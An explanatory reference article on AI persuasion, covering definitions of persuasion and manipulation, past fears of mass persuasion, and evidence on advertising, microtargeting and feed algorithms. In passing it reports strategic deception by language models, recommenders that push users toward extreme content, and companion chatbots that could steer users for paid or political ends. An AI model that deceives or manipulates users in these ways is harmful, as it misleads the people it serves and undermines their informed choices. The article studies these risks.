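# Highly Persuasive AI and the Vulnerability of Human Belief

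## Persuasion, manipulation and the ways belief is vulnerable

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, favour or do, through messages or conversation. Most of the systems involved are large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large bodies of text and write fluent replies to whatever a user types. The same systems that people use to look things up, draft letters and get advice can also argue for a candidate, a product or a vaccine. Writers disagree about whether this is a new kind of influence or a stronger, cheaper and wider-reaching version of what advertisers and campaigns have always done. The philosopher McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, focuses instead on the small number of powerful actors who may come to dominate the arguments available to a society.

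Suppose a city is about to vote on a property tax to pay for a tram line, and one voter is undecided. Four persuaders each ask her whether she will vote yes.

The television advertisement for the tram shows everyone the same thirty seconds. It cannot respond to the voter's objection, but her neighbours, the newspapers and the tram's opponents have all seen it too. The targeted post reaches her because her data suggest that she commutes, so it is about journey times. Her neighbour, who owns a large house, gets a different post or none, and neither of them knows what the other has read. The canvasser at the door can listen to her and, if she says the tax worries her, answer that worry, perhaps badly, while she watches his face. He also gets tired, and if he is too dishonest or persistent, the whole street will hear about it.

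A voter may open a chatbot to ask when the polling station closes. *Can AI persuade us?* (Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan) points out that such a system replies in real time and adapts to cues in the conversation, so nobody has fixed the message in advance. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of the research by Jones and Bergen (2024), adds some less obvious features. The system can ask the voter questions and use the answers. It can wait to make an argument until it has enough information to present it well. Its training text contains far more facts, and far more versions of each objection, than any canvasser has come across. The social and reputational consequences that discourage people from lying do not apply to it, and each further conversation costs very little.

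Much of this has a precedent. Direct mail drew on personal data, canvassers responded to what people said, and television reached a whole city. No canvasser could do all of this at once, but whether combining old features amounts to a new kind of influence depends partly on what persuasion is.

### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state by communicating with them, while they keep some freedom. A failed attempt is therefore not persuasion, and neither is a chance remark that changes a stranger's mind, because the speaker didn't intend it to. The freedom condition excludes coercion, which works on a person's options. An employer who threatens to sack any staff who vote for a new tram gives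 them a strong reason to vote no, but no reason to think the tram is a bad idea.

Writers disagree about whether manipulation is a type of persuasion. McKenna treats it as an alternative to persuasion because it gets around the target's freedom. Jones and Bergen treat it as a type of persuasion, partly because a person or system instructed to change someone's opinion will probably use both fair and unfair methods, and an experimenter measuring the result cannot easily separate their effects. The broader definition is more practical for AI, so "AI persuasion" includes manipulation.

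Rational persuasion is the narrower and supposedly innocent thing. McKenna takes its definition from a 2024 paper by the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, who set four conditions:

1. The persuader brings it about that another person adopts some attitude.
2. The persuader does so only by giving that person reasons for adopting it.
3. The person adopts it because they recognise at least some of those reasons.
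4. The persuader intends all of this.

The third condition excludes a voter who listens to the canvasser, does her own reading, and comes to support the tram for reasons he never mentioned. The second condition is harder to apply than it looks. McKenna gives the example of a film that shows conditions on factory farms with almost no narration. The film states no reasons, and much of its power depends on not stating them, yet someone who turns against factory farming after watching it seems to be responding to reasons just as much as someone who read the argument as premises and a conclusion. McKenna concludes that a persuader's method and the rationality of the resulting change of mind are separate matters, so a method that fails the definition can still produce a rational change of mind.

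Rational persuasion can also be manipulative. A historian who states only true facts in a neutral tone, but selects them to make a favourite cause look good, may well be engaging in rational persuasion, and McKenna still calls such a person manipulative. Thomas Mitchell similarly argues that an online campaign that chooses who sees which arguments is liable to mislead its audience even if it uses only rational persuasion. In the tram post, for example, every sentence may be true and relevant to a commuter, and she still comes away with a false picture of what the campaign is proposing overall.

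So a persuader who gives reasons may still be doing something wrong, and much of the moral judgment depends on whether the persuasion is manipulative. Philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reviews the main proposals and finds problem cases for most of them.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Other philosophers tie manipulation more directly to deception. The hidden-influence definition fits a chatbot that drifts from polling hours to the merits of trams, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parent knows exactly what is going on. Yet people ordinarily call nagging manipulative, as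 they do peer pressure and guilt trips.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason seems to cover either too little or too much. Taken literally, the definition would include subliminal advertising, if that worked as well as people imagine, but very little else. Even a guilt trip might not count, because its target may be thinking hard. If "bypasses reason" means any non-rational influence, the definition also includes graphic pictures of the damage that smoking does. Smokers often learn nothing new from those pictures, but it is far from obvious that the pictures manipulate anyone.

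In 1978 Joel Rudinow proposed that a manipulator either deceives people or plays on some supposed weakness of theirs. This definition can account for nagging, but it is harder to apply to a surgeon who must tell a patient the odds. Patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90 per cent survive than when they hear that 10 per cent die, and the surgeon has to say one of these first. It is unclear whether she is playing on a weakness when she does. One defence is that she could not avoid framing the odds in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers on a crowded train cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. That reply seems right about the man, but it does not settle whether a well-meaning surgeon is manipulating her patient. There is still no consensus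 on which psychological mechanisms make such a nudge manipulative.

Michael Klenk proposed in 2022 that manipulation depends on the influencer's attitude, and that a manipulator uses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the target. This definition is appealing for AI because a company could reward a model for winning agreement, and never check whether its arguments are any good, without wanting to deceive anyone. But a job applicant who wears a good suit to an interview is probably also choosing what works, without considering whether the suit reveals how well they would do the job. Calling that manipulation sounds wrong, or at least makes the word a much weaker criticism.

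Some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes one should identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. For this, it is enough to define manipulation roughly as influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgement or exploiting its weaknesses.

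### Why belief is vulnerable

Nobody can simply decide to believe that the tram will cost nothing, even for a large bribe. Philosophers disagree about how far belief is under voluntary control, but cases like this are hard for doxastic voluntarism, the view that belief is voluntary, to explain. This limit protects people in part, since a threat can make a voter say that she supports the tram but cannot make her think it a good idea. It also leaves them vulnerable, because if belief follows what looks like evidence, then whoever arranges what looks like evidence can influence what she believes, and she cannot prevent this by an act of will. An argument that strikes her as good will move her to some degree, whoever made it and for whatever purpose.

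In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) argues that people can step back from their beliefs and reflect on them to some extent, whether or not they can control their beliefs voluntarily. The example is Claire, who grew up among racists, took on their beliefs, and later learned that science doesn't support those beliefs. Claire is free to change her mind, but whether she manages it depends a good deal on her surroundings. Someone may aim propaganda at her to influence what she believes. Her beliefs also depend on whether she hears dissenting views and what information her devices show her by default, and these can affect her without anyone intending it.

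Her surroundings matter so much because nearly everyone gets most of their knowledge from other people. The tram voter has not surveyed the route or audited the budget. She relies on engineers, journalists and officials, most of whom rely on others in turn. Philosophers who study the social side of knowledge have stressed this dependence for decades, and McKenna, in *Sophistry on steroids?*, traces the point to John Hardwig's 1985 work. McKenna also stresses that people would lack a large part of what they know without this dependence, so a voter who resolved to trust nobody would end up more ignorant and no safer. Epistemic vulnerability is the permanent exposure to error that everyone has because they rely on others for evidence and testimony.

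Doxastic vulnerability is a temporary state in which a person is unusually open to having their beliefs changed. The term comes from *How to Change Minds Ethically* (2026), an article about psychedelic therapy in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, which also proposes four norms for changing other people's beliefs. Its central claim about the state is that whoever puts a person into it takes on a moral responsibility to prevent or reduce the harm that may follow. The harm can be serious. In *The Hard Problem Of Psychedelic Exceptionalism*, Zech describes a trial of psilocybin for anorexia in which two of the ten participants reported recovering memories of forgotten events. People can feel very certain of such memories, and researchers are sharply divided over whether to believe them.

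Applying the term to AI extends it considerably. A therapist gives a known drug to a patient who has agreed to take it, the acute effects last some hours, and someone trained is in the room. A chatbot gives no drug, but people may come to it already in a fragile state, such as after a death or in the middle of a sleepless night, and weeks of intimate conversation might bring some users into one. Whether that happens, and whether the result resembles the effect of a drug, are empirical questions. The moral claim applies to AI more easily, at least as a conditional. If a company's product does put people into such a state, the company has the responsibilities that go with doing so.

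### Persuasion without an intention

O'Keefe's definition requires persuasion to be intentional, and the fourth condition above requires the same of rational persuasion. Many philosophers doubt that AI systems have intentions. If they are right, no chatbot has ever persuaded anyone under these definitions, but that would be a poor reason to dismiss the subject.

McKenna's paper on AI considers three ways to reconcile AI persuasion with a definition that requires intention. The first is to drop intention from the definition. The second is to argue that AI systems do have mental states, which is hard to show. The third is to treat AI as a technology of persuasion, like radio, and locate the intention in whoever deploys it. McKenna takes the third approach and holds that the deployer persuades by using the system to supply reasons.

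This works well for a campaign that sets up a chatbot to win votes for the tram, but less well where nobody meant to persuade. Burtell and Woodside (2023) warn in *Artificial Influence* that systems may persuade even when their makers did not explicitly design them to. Jones and Bergen give three reasons why a model might produce text that looks like an attempt to persuade: its training text contained examples of persuasion, its developers rewarded persuasive output, or someone instructed it to persuade. A person who gives that instruction has a purpose, but developers who reward persuasive output may only be trying to please users, and the millions of people who wrote the training text did not have this voter in mind.

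A definition of AI deception that ignores intention and covers every output that leaves someone with a false belief would put a random error in the same class as a falsehood that a system produces only when falsehood is rewarded. Jones and Bergen distinguish the two without referring to mental states. They call a system strategically deceptive if it can give true answers but selectively gives false ones when instructions or incentives favour them. One can test for this by changing the incentives and observing the output.

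Persuasion does not seem to require understanding either. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that language models often swayed both participants and audiences in debates, but the same models could not show that they understood the deeper structure of a dialogue when the researchers questioned them about it. Later models may do better on such questions, but the ability to persuade can still exist without understanding, and researchers can measure an effect on the voter's beliefs whether or not anything in the machine meant to produce it. The loose definition is therefore sensible for measurement. Questions of consent and blame are different because they require finding a person or a company to hold responsible.

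### Three tests of a difference in kind

The dispute over psychedelics resembles the one over AI. Everyone agrees that psychedelic treatment is distinctive, but they disagree about whether it needs rules that medicine has never had before. According to Zech, the sceptics (Earp and colleagues) ask anyone who thinks it does to name the ethical principle under threat, explain how the treatment threatens it, and show that no other treatment threatens it in the same way. The last demand is hard to meet, because a single precedent defeats the claim. For AI, it would be too strict to use alone, because old protections can fail even when the influence works by familiar means. The three tests that follow are this reference's own.

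The mechanism test is whether AI changes beliefs by a new mechanism. Reasons, emotion, repetition and trust in the speaker are all old mechanisms. To meet the test, AI would have to change beliefs in a way that none of these explains. Using more arguments, or choosing them better, would not be enough.

The defence test is whether AI removes a defence that earlier influence left standing. The tram voter had several. She could read the canvasser's face, his reputation kept him roughly honest, and the advertisement was public, so opponents could answer it. Like most people, she also tends to check sources and claims before accepting them, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* found that people became more critical of the arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved, so this defence depends on their having the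 suspicion. AI could remove a defence even if it differs from earlier influence only in degree. If the voter was protected by the expense of sending a tireless and well-briefed person to every door, a fall in price is enough to remove that protection.

The safeguard test is whether institutional safeguards built for earlier kinds of influence stop working. Rules that an advertisement must name its sponsor, or that a campaign must keep a public copy, are written for messages that exist before they reach the voter and that many people receive in the same form. A chatbot composes its replies during the conversation, so these rules fit it poorly, but they may still work if adapted. Zech notes that medicine already has protections against abuse in talk therapy and under general anaesthesia, and that clinics could adapt these for psychedelic sessions. A yes on the safeguard test should therefore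 mean that the old rules fail even after a serious attempt to adapt them. One easy adaptation is to print the sponsor's name at the top of the chat window, and researchers can measure whether this changes how much the chat persuades people.

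## Earlier fears about mass persuasion and what was measured

Plato criticized professional persuaders in the fourth century BC. In his dialogue *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that he has talked patients into treatment when his brother, a doctor, could not. He adds that an orator could beat a doctor before an assembly choosing a public physician. Socrates gets him to concede that this works only on listeners who know no medicine. Socrates argues that oratory uses flattery to produce conviction without knowledge, much as a pastry cook would beat a doctor before a jury of children. McKenna's title, *Sophistry on steroids?*, extends this concern to AI.

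Edward Bernays, an early public relations consultant, argued in *Propaganda* (1928) that managing mass opinion was necessary in a democracy. He promoted products by linking them to things people already cared about. *The Peril of Persuasion in the Big Tech Age*, an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, describes how Bernays hired women to smoke in New York's 1929 Easter parade so that cigarettes would stand for women's emancipation. The stunt caused a scandal, but it is hard to say how many women took up smoking because of it, since women's smoking had been rising for years.

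In *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), the journalist Vance Packard warned that advertisers were using psychologists to uncover anxieties and desires that customers would not admit to, and building advertisements around them. Later that year, the market researcher James Vicary said he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a New Jersey cinema screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, and that popcorn sales had risen by more than half. He never published proper data, and in 1962 he admitted to a trade magazine that he had collected too little to draw any conclusions.

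Fear of subliminal advertising survived the admission. Schneier describes a new scare in the 1970s about images of sex and death supposedly hidden in the ice cubes and cigarette smoke of printed advertisements. He calls it nearly all a hoax, but two US federal agencies still declared the technique illegal. Subliminal messages can have a small effect. In 2006 Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of a drink at people in a laboratory and made them more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty.

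### Created wants and measured sales

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that if a firm's advertising creates the want that its product satisfies, satisfying that want is poor evidence that the product has made anyone better off. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that this does not follow, because people learn nearly all their wants, beyond food, shelter and sex, from those around them. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, but that does not make novels worthless. Hayek accepted that producers try to shape people's wants, but he denied that any single producer could determine them, because each competes with all the others.

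Hayek seems right that a want can be both learned and worth satisfying. His point about competition is empirical, and it would be weaker if one persuader dominated the market.

Galbraith's argument also depends on advertising being powerful, and most field estimates of its effect are modest. In 2021 Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman estimated how television advertising affected the sales of 288 American consumer brands. For the median brand, doubling the advertising would raise sales by about 1 per cent, and for more than 80 per cent of brands the last dollar spent on advertising earned back less than a dollar. When eBay turned off its search advertisements in some regions, Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that sales fell little on average, because regular customers came to the site anyway. The advertisements did bring in people who had rarely or never bought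 there.

Randall Lewis and David Reiley found a larger effect in an experiment with 1.6 million customers of a retailer, where online advertising raised purchases by about 5 per cent. Most of the increase came in physical shops and from people who never clicked, so counting clicks would have missed it. Returns are also hard to measure. Lewis and Justin Rao examined 25 large advertising experiments and found that the plausible range for the return on spending was typically more than 100 percentage points wide. If firms often cannot tell whether their advertising is profitable, they are probably not creating demand at will.

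### Campaigns and political advertisements

Social scientists have long doubted that the media change political opinions directly. Badouard (2026), in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, traces this doubt to the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, who argued in the 1950s that people get their opinions mainly from their social circle. On this view, the media influence opinion indirectly, through "opinion leaders" who follow the news and discuss it with others.

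Randomised trials with real campaigns came later. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field studies of post, phone calls, canvassing and advertisements, and added nine new ones. In a typical study, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compare how they and the uncontacted voters vote or answer a survey. For contact within two months of a US general election, the earlier studies gave an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, with a plausible range of −0.29 to 0.55. After adding their own canvassing studies, Kalla and Broockman estimated the effect of personal contact at 0.58 points, still statistically indistinguishable from zero.

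The tram voter is easier to persuade than these figures suggest, because she is voting on a ballot measure. In ballot measure campaigns, where voters have no party label to guide them, the average effect was 3.2 points. The canvassing organisation that raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia had no detectable effect in the randomised trials close to the 2016 general election. Kalla and Broockman think that by the last weeks of a general election most voters have a party to follow and have already heard the arguments they are likely to remember. Campaigns can persuade people earlier in the year, but not for long. Television advertisements for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, raised his support by about 5 points, and the effect was gone within a week.

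A small average could hide large effects on particular people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck looked for such effects in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020). Over 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign, they randomly assigned 34,000 people to see either current campaign advertisements, of which they tested 49, or a car insurance advertisement. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Attack advertisements did about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally.

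The *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* reports that the largest positive result from a single week was 0.43 points on the five-point scale, nearly nine times the average. If journals had published only the statistically significant weeks, readers might have based a theory of persuasion on results that were mostly noise.

A larger archive shows some real variation between advertisements. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. Measured straight after viewing, the average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Advertisements commonly did 50 per cent better or worse than average. Neither academic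 theories nor consultants' rules of thumb reliably predicted which would do better, and what worked in 2018 often didn't in 2020.

Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects outside a survey, where nobody has to watch to the end. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements, shown more than 1.1 million times, in a real election and found only a small effect on the vote in the areas that received them.

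### Cambridge Analytica and microtargeting

In 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The company had boasted that it could infer each voter's personality from such data and send them a message tailored to it. People feared that the company had exploited the weak point in each voter's judgement with messages no one else could see.

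The company did misuse data, but there is little evidence that it persuaded people, and no one has shown that it changed the result of an election. Britain's data protection regulator examined the company's records and reported in 2020 that it had mostly used widely available methods. The regulator also thought the company's predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the data used to build them, and found that some of the company's staff had doubted the predictions.

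The best-known evidence for targeting by personality is a 2017 study in which Sandra Matz and colleagues showed Facebook advertisements to more than three million people. Advertisements that matched the viewer's personality produced up to 50 per cent more purchases than those that did not, but the beauty advertisements behind this figure led to only a few hundred purchases. Critics also pointed out that Facebook's software chose which users in each group saw the advertisement, so the comparison was not properly random.

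Ben Tappin and colleagues ran a cleaner test in 2023, comparing microtargeted political messages with other strategies, such as giving everyone the single best message. In one study, targeting outperformed the other strategies by 70 per cent or more on average, though mostly on one of the two policies tested. Using more than one fact about each person gave no detectable further gain, which counts against the view that targeting gets its power from thousands of data points.

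*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, published by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues in March 2026, examined targeting as campaigns practised it. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research, but the academics had the final say over the analysis. For the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, the team removed all political advertisements from the feeds of some randomly chosen users. For another group, on Facebook only, they removed just the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own lists and data. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Neither change had a detectable effect on turnout, polarisation, political knowledge, donations or opinion of the candidates.

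Part of the explanation is that campaigns were mostly not trying to change minds. They aimed their advertisements largely at their own supporters, and of the presidential advertisements that the Facebook control group saw, 46 per cent were for fundraising and 26 per cent for persuasion. The null result is therefore weaker evidence about what a campaign could do if it concentrated on undecided voters.

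Trial and error may identify such voters better than personality does. In a 2017 summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman describe a canvassing organisation that ran early experiments to find which kinds of voter responded, then sent its canvassers to similar people. In one state this gained an estimated 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition would have. The estimate depends on stronger assumptions than a randomised trial does, so it is suggestive at most.

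### Hypernudging and social media feeds

An ordinary nudge is a fixed change in how someone presents a choice, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" in 2017 for a version that keeps changing. According to *Hypernudging and Predictive Design* (Simion, 2025), software records what each person does, adjusts what it shows them next, and repeats the process, which makes the influence hard to notice or contest. One of Simion's examples is a news feed that ranks posts by how much reaction they will provoke. Such a feed might shape what people think about without offering any arguments.

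Experiments with social media feeds come closest to testing this. Around the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from George Washington University, reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. In a companion experiment, the team removed reshared posts for three months from the feeds of some Facebook users, who then saw far less political news. According to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), neither experiment detectably changed polarisation or political attitudes.

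After the election, Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes reduced the misinformation that the feed experiment's control group saw, so the experiment did not compare the new feed with Facebook's ordinary one.

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave the platforms altogether. They offered 27 per cent of about 35,000 users $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to deactivate for one week. Polarisation, turnout and trust in the election hardly changed. But people who left Facebook knew less about recent news, and people who left either platform took less part in politics, mainly because they posted less and signed fewer online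 petitions. Leaving Facebook may also have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, although that estimate fell just short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

All of these experiments took away something people were already used to. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of introducing it. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Turning the algorithm off changed hardly anything. But users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of the Ukrainian president. Their party loyalties stayed the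 same.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arose because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. The result from turning the algorithm on is based on only about 1,200 people, all of whom had been using a setting that a minority of users choose, and the plausible range for the 4.7-point effect runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Still, that result is a good reason not to conclude that the algorithm never had an effect just because removing it changed nothing.

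Experiments on individuals also miss effects that reach people through others. Someone who quits Facebook for six weeks still talks to friends who use it, reads journalists who use it, and chooses between candidates who have adapted to it.

### Why small effects can still matter

If a campaign wins over one voter in 800, it gains 1,250 votes for every million people it contacts, and the margin moves by 2,500 if those votes come from its opponent. In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Yale University's announcement of the advertising study, Coppock noted that effects this small could still decide a close election.

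Advertisements may also be worth a campaign's money even if their effect on the whole electorate is too small to detect. In the advertising experiment, Allcott and colleagues could not rule out that $1,000 of Facebook advertising yields as many as 30 net votes. An earlier estimate for television was about six.

Hewitt and colleagues calculate that campaigns could get the most from their media budgets by spending more than a tenth of the money on testing which advertisements work. The gains go mainly to rich campaigns, which can afford to show the best advertisement to millions of people.

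The argument that persuasion builds through repetition is weaker. Most trials measure a single contact, and Kalla and Broockman accept that many contacts might add up. But the average Facebook user in the advertising experiment's control group saw 132 political advertisements in six weeks, and removing all such advertisements for the treatment group made no detectable difference. Rival campaigns also repeat their messages to the same voters.

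### What AI has to be compared with

Warnings about a technique that people cannot resist have mostly been wrong. Vicary's experiment was worthless as evidence, and Cambridge Analytica exaggerated what it could do. Bernays and Packard were right that persuaders study people's desires, but judging by the sales figures, this doesn't seem to give them much control. Yeung's concern has better support, at least on X, where the algorithm changed whom people followed and which issues they prioritized. Plato's view also has some support, since campaigns are most effective in primaries and ballot measures, and early in the year, when voters have less information.

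The right baseline for AI persuasion depends on how researchers measure it. Studies of AI usually report a persuasive effect, meaning the shift in average agreement on a 0 to 100 scale compared with a control group, often measured immediately after the conversation. Comparing that with the 0.13 points from campaign contact late in a general election would make AI look far stronger than it is. A fairer comparison is with advertisements that people watch in a survey and answer questions about immediately, which had an average effect of between about 1 and 2 points. Even then the units differ, because a two-point shift in average agreement is not the same as changing two votes in a hundred.

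The best comparison is a person or a written message given the same task, audience and time as the AI. For a question like the tram tax, the AI should also beat the roughly 3 points that ordinary campaigning achieves on ballot measures, and the effect should last until polling day. Researchers would also need to record which sources people turn to afterwards, because a survey of attitudes alone could miss the kind of change that Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

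## The case that AI persuasion is a new kind of influence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the word "hypersuasion" for the influence that AI can have on people's views and choices. In *Hypersuasion* (2024), he describes this influence as relentless, vast in scope, always available and cheap, and says it is efficient because a machine fits the content to each individual. He thinks AI can influence a person more deeply, and reach more people, than earlier technologies could.

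*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Floridi, 2024) separates the moral problems that AI worsens or reshapes, such as bias and the loss of privacy, from those it creates, and explicitly places hypersuasion in the second group. It defines hypersuasion broadly, as AI's pervasive ability to limit and shape people's capacity to decide freely by steering their thoughts and feelings in directions that an algorithm has set in advance. This includes software that picks someone's next film, suggests a school or a job, or selects the news they see.

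These examples only weakly support the claim that AI persuasion is a new kind of influence. Software recommended films long before people talked to chatbots, and experiments on social media feeds mostly found little effect on attitudes, except on X. Floridi's features are also matters of degree, since one persuader can be cheaper or more relentless than another without being a different kind of persuader. A defender of the claim has to explain why enough of these features together would change the voter's situation.

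Floridi thinks the technology encourages both good and evil uses, and that losing some autonomy may even benefit the person who loses it, as when a machine talks a smoker into quitting. He proposes privacy protection, fair competition among persuaders, clear accountability and education, all backed by law. Privacy would limit the data available for tailoring, and competition would give the tram's opponents a machine of their own. All of these remedies are familiar from earlier debates about the media. That slightly weakens the case that AI persuasion is new, though existing remedies can also apply to new problems.

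### Persuasion that nobody planned

In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, used discriminatory language. Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, and went public after Google put him on leave. Burtell and Woodside cite this as an example of the unintended persuasion they warn about. It is only one anecdote, but it suggests a difference from human persuasion, since a canvasser rarely wins people over to a cause that neither he nor his employer supports.

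Burtell and Woodside also describe how this could happen on a large scale. A recommender system rewarded for predicting clicks can score better if its users become easier to predict. If people with extreme views are more predictable, the system can raise its score by showing extreme material. It is unclear whether this happens in practice. The evidence they cite is a simulation in which a recommender shifted artificial users' preferences away from how they would otherwise have developed.

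Unplanned persuasion has no sponsor, so it is a problem for any rule that requires a message to name one. It is less of a problem for product liability, since a toy maker can be liable for a choking hazard that nobody intended.

Burtell and Woodside's other main concern is persuasion through a lasting relationship. The makers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, designed it to keep conversations going. By their own count, an average session lasted 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual partner that suggests a restaurant for dinner because the restaurant has paid for the mention. After a televised debate, the same partner might ask what the user thought and then cast doubt on one of the candidates. Celebrities already use their popularity to sell products, but they record one message for everyone and cannot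 talk with each fan about their day.

Such a relationship could also defeat an existing safeguard, customers' skepticism of advertising. American regulators do not evaluate "puffery", such as a claim that something is the best product ever, presumably because customers discount it. But customers may not discount the same claim from an assistant they trust. Regulators could adapt by treating an assistant's recommendations more strictly than claims on an advertising poster.

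Burtell and Woodside also list weaknesses of AI persuaders. An AI system lacks personal experience, such as having tasted the food it recommends, and people may distrust the company that runs it. AI systems also lack bodies, though synthetic voices and video have made this less of a handicap since the paper was written in 2023.

### The argument from asymmetry

Mark Esposito, Josh Entsminger and Terence Tse argue in the Gulf Times article *The threat of persuasive AI* that a conversation with a persuasive chatbot is lopsided. The chatbot takes no emotional or physical risk when it tries to change someone's mind, and there is very little chance of anyone persuading it in return. A user may get it to concede a point, but the concession lasts only for that conversation, and the exchange may become training material.

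The people a human canvasser talks to can change his mind. If a shopkeeper tells him that the building project he is promoting will ruin her, he may feel ashamed of promoting it. If forty residents tell him the same thing, he may stop volunteering or go back and argue with the campaign. Canvassing therefore carries some information from voters to campaigns, and a bad cause may have trouble keeping its volunteers. A chatbot would make the case to the fortieth resident exactly as it did to the first. The campaign could learn more from the chatbot's transcripts than any volunteer could report, but it might use them only to improve the chatbot's replies to objections like the shopkeeper's.

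Like a chatbot, a billboard risks nothing and cannot be persuaded. Chatbots are new because they combine this asymmetry with what looks like a discussion, where people tend to assume that the other side could be persuaded. A canvasser who admits that an objection is good gives something up, so the voter can reasonably take the admission as a sign of fairness. A chatbot gives up nothing by saying the same words. The company behind it does have something at stake, however, because it can lose customers or a lawsuit if its product deceives people.

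Esposito and colleagues doubt that labelling chatbots as machines would solve the problem. In the 1960s, people formed attachments to ELIZA, a simple chatbot at MIT, even though they knew it was a program. Labels can therefore fail, but they may still help, because people in the debate experiments became more critical when they suspected an AI.

### Old features in a new combination

Unlike the tram voter's other persuaders, a chatbot can answer objections in a million private conversations at once. The table compares these persuaders in typical cases.

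| | Television advertisement | Social media feed | Canvasser | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | None | Adjusts what it shows next | Answers objections | Answers objections at once, for as long as the user likes |
| Personalisation | By channel and time slot | From recorded behaviour | From what the voter says and how she looks | From what the user says, plus any stored data |
| Scale | A whole city | Millions of users | A few dozen households in an evening | Millions of conversations at once |
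| Cost of reaching one more person | Very low | Very low | An employee's or volunteer's time | Low |
| Visibility to others | Everyone sees the same thing | Posts are often public, but each feed differs | Neighbours may compare notes | Usually only the user and the company |
| Stake in the outcome | The sponsor's money and reputation | The platform's revenue | His own reputation, feelings and beliefs | None for the machine; money and reputation for the company |

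The case for novelty should not rest mainly on personalisation. A chatbot can gather personal information, and the first part of the research framework described in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) covers how it might do so. But Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* notes that researchers still dispute the effects of personalised messages, which seem small if they exist at all.

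A better argument is that AI could spread a false claim both widely and in private. This was rarely possible before, which gave voters some protection. If a campaign claims in a television advertisement that a proposed tram will cut every journey in half, the whole city hears it, including the tram's opponents, who can reply. If a canvasser says it on a doorstep, nobody may ever correct him, but he can mislead only a few dozen households in an evening. A chatbot could say it to a hundred thousand voters, each in private and in slightly different words, and the opponents might never find out.

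Targeted posts were an exception, and so were push polls, in which callers spread a smear while pretending to conduct a survey. But a push poll needs many callers, any of whom might refuse to read the script or might call a newspaper. Burtell and Woodside expect persuasive AI to remove nearly all humans from the process, including those who might object. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar point about force in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Even a dictator currently depends on supporters who could desert, but would depend on them much less with an automated army and police.

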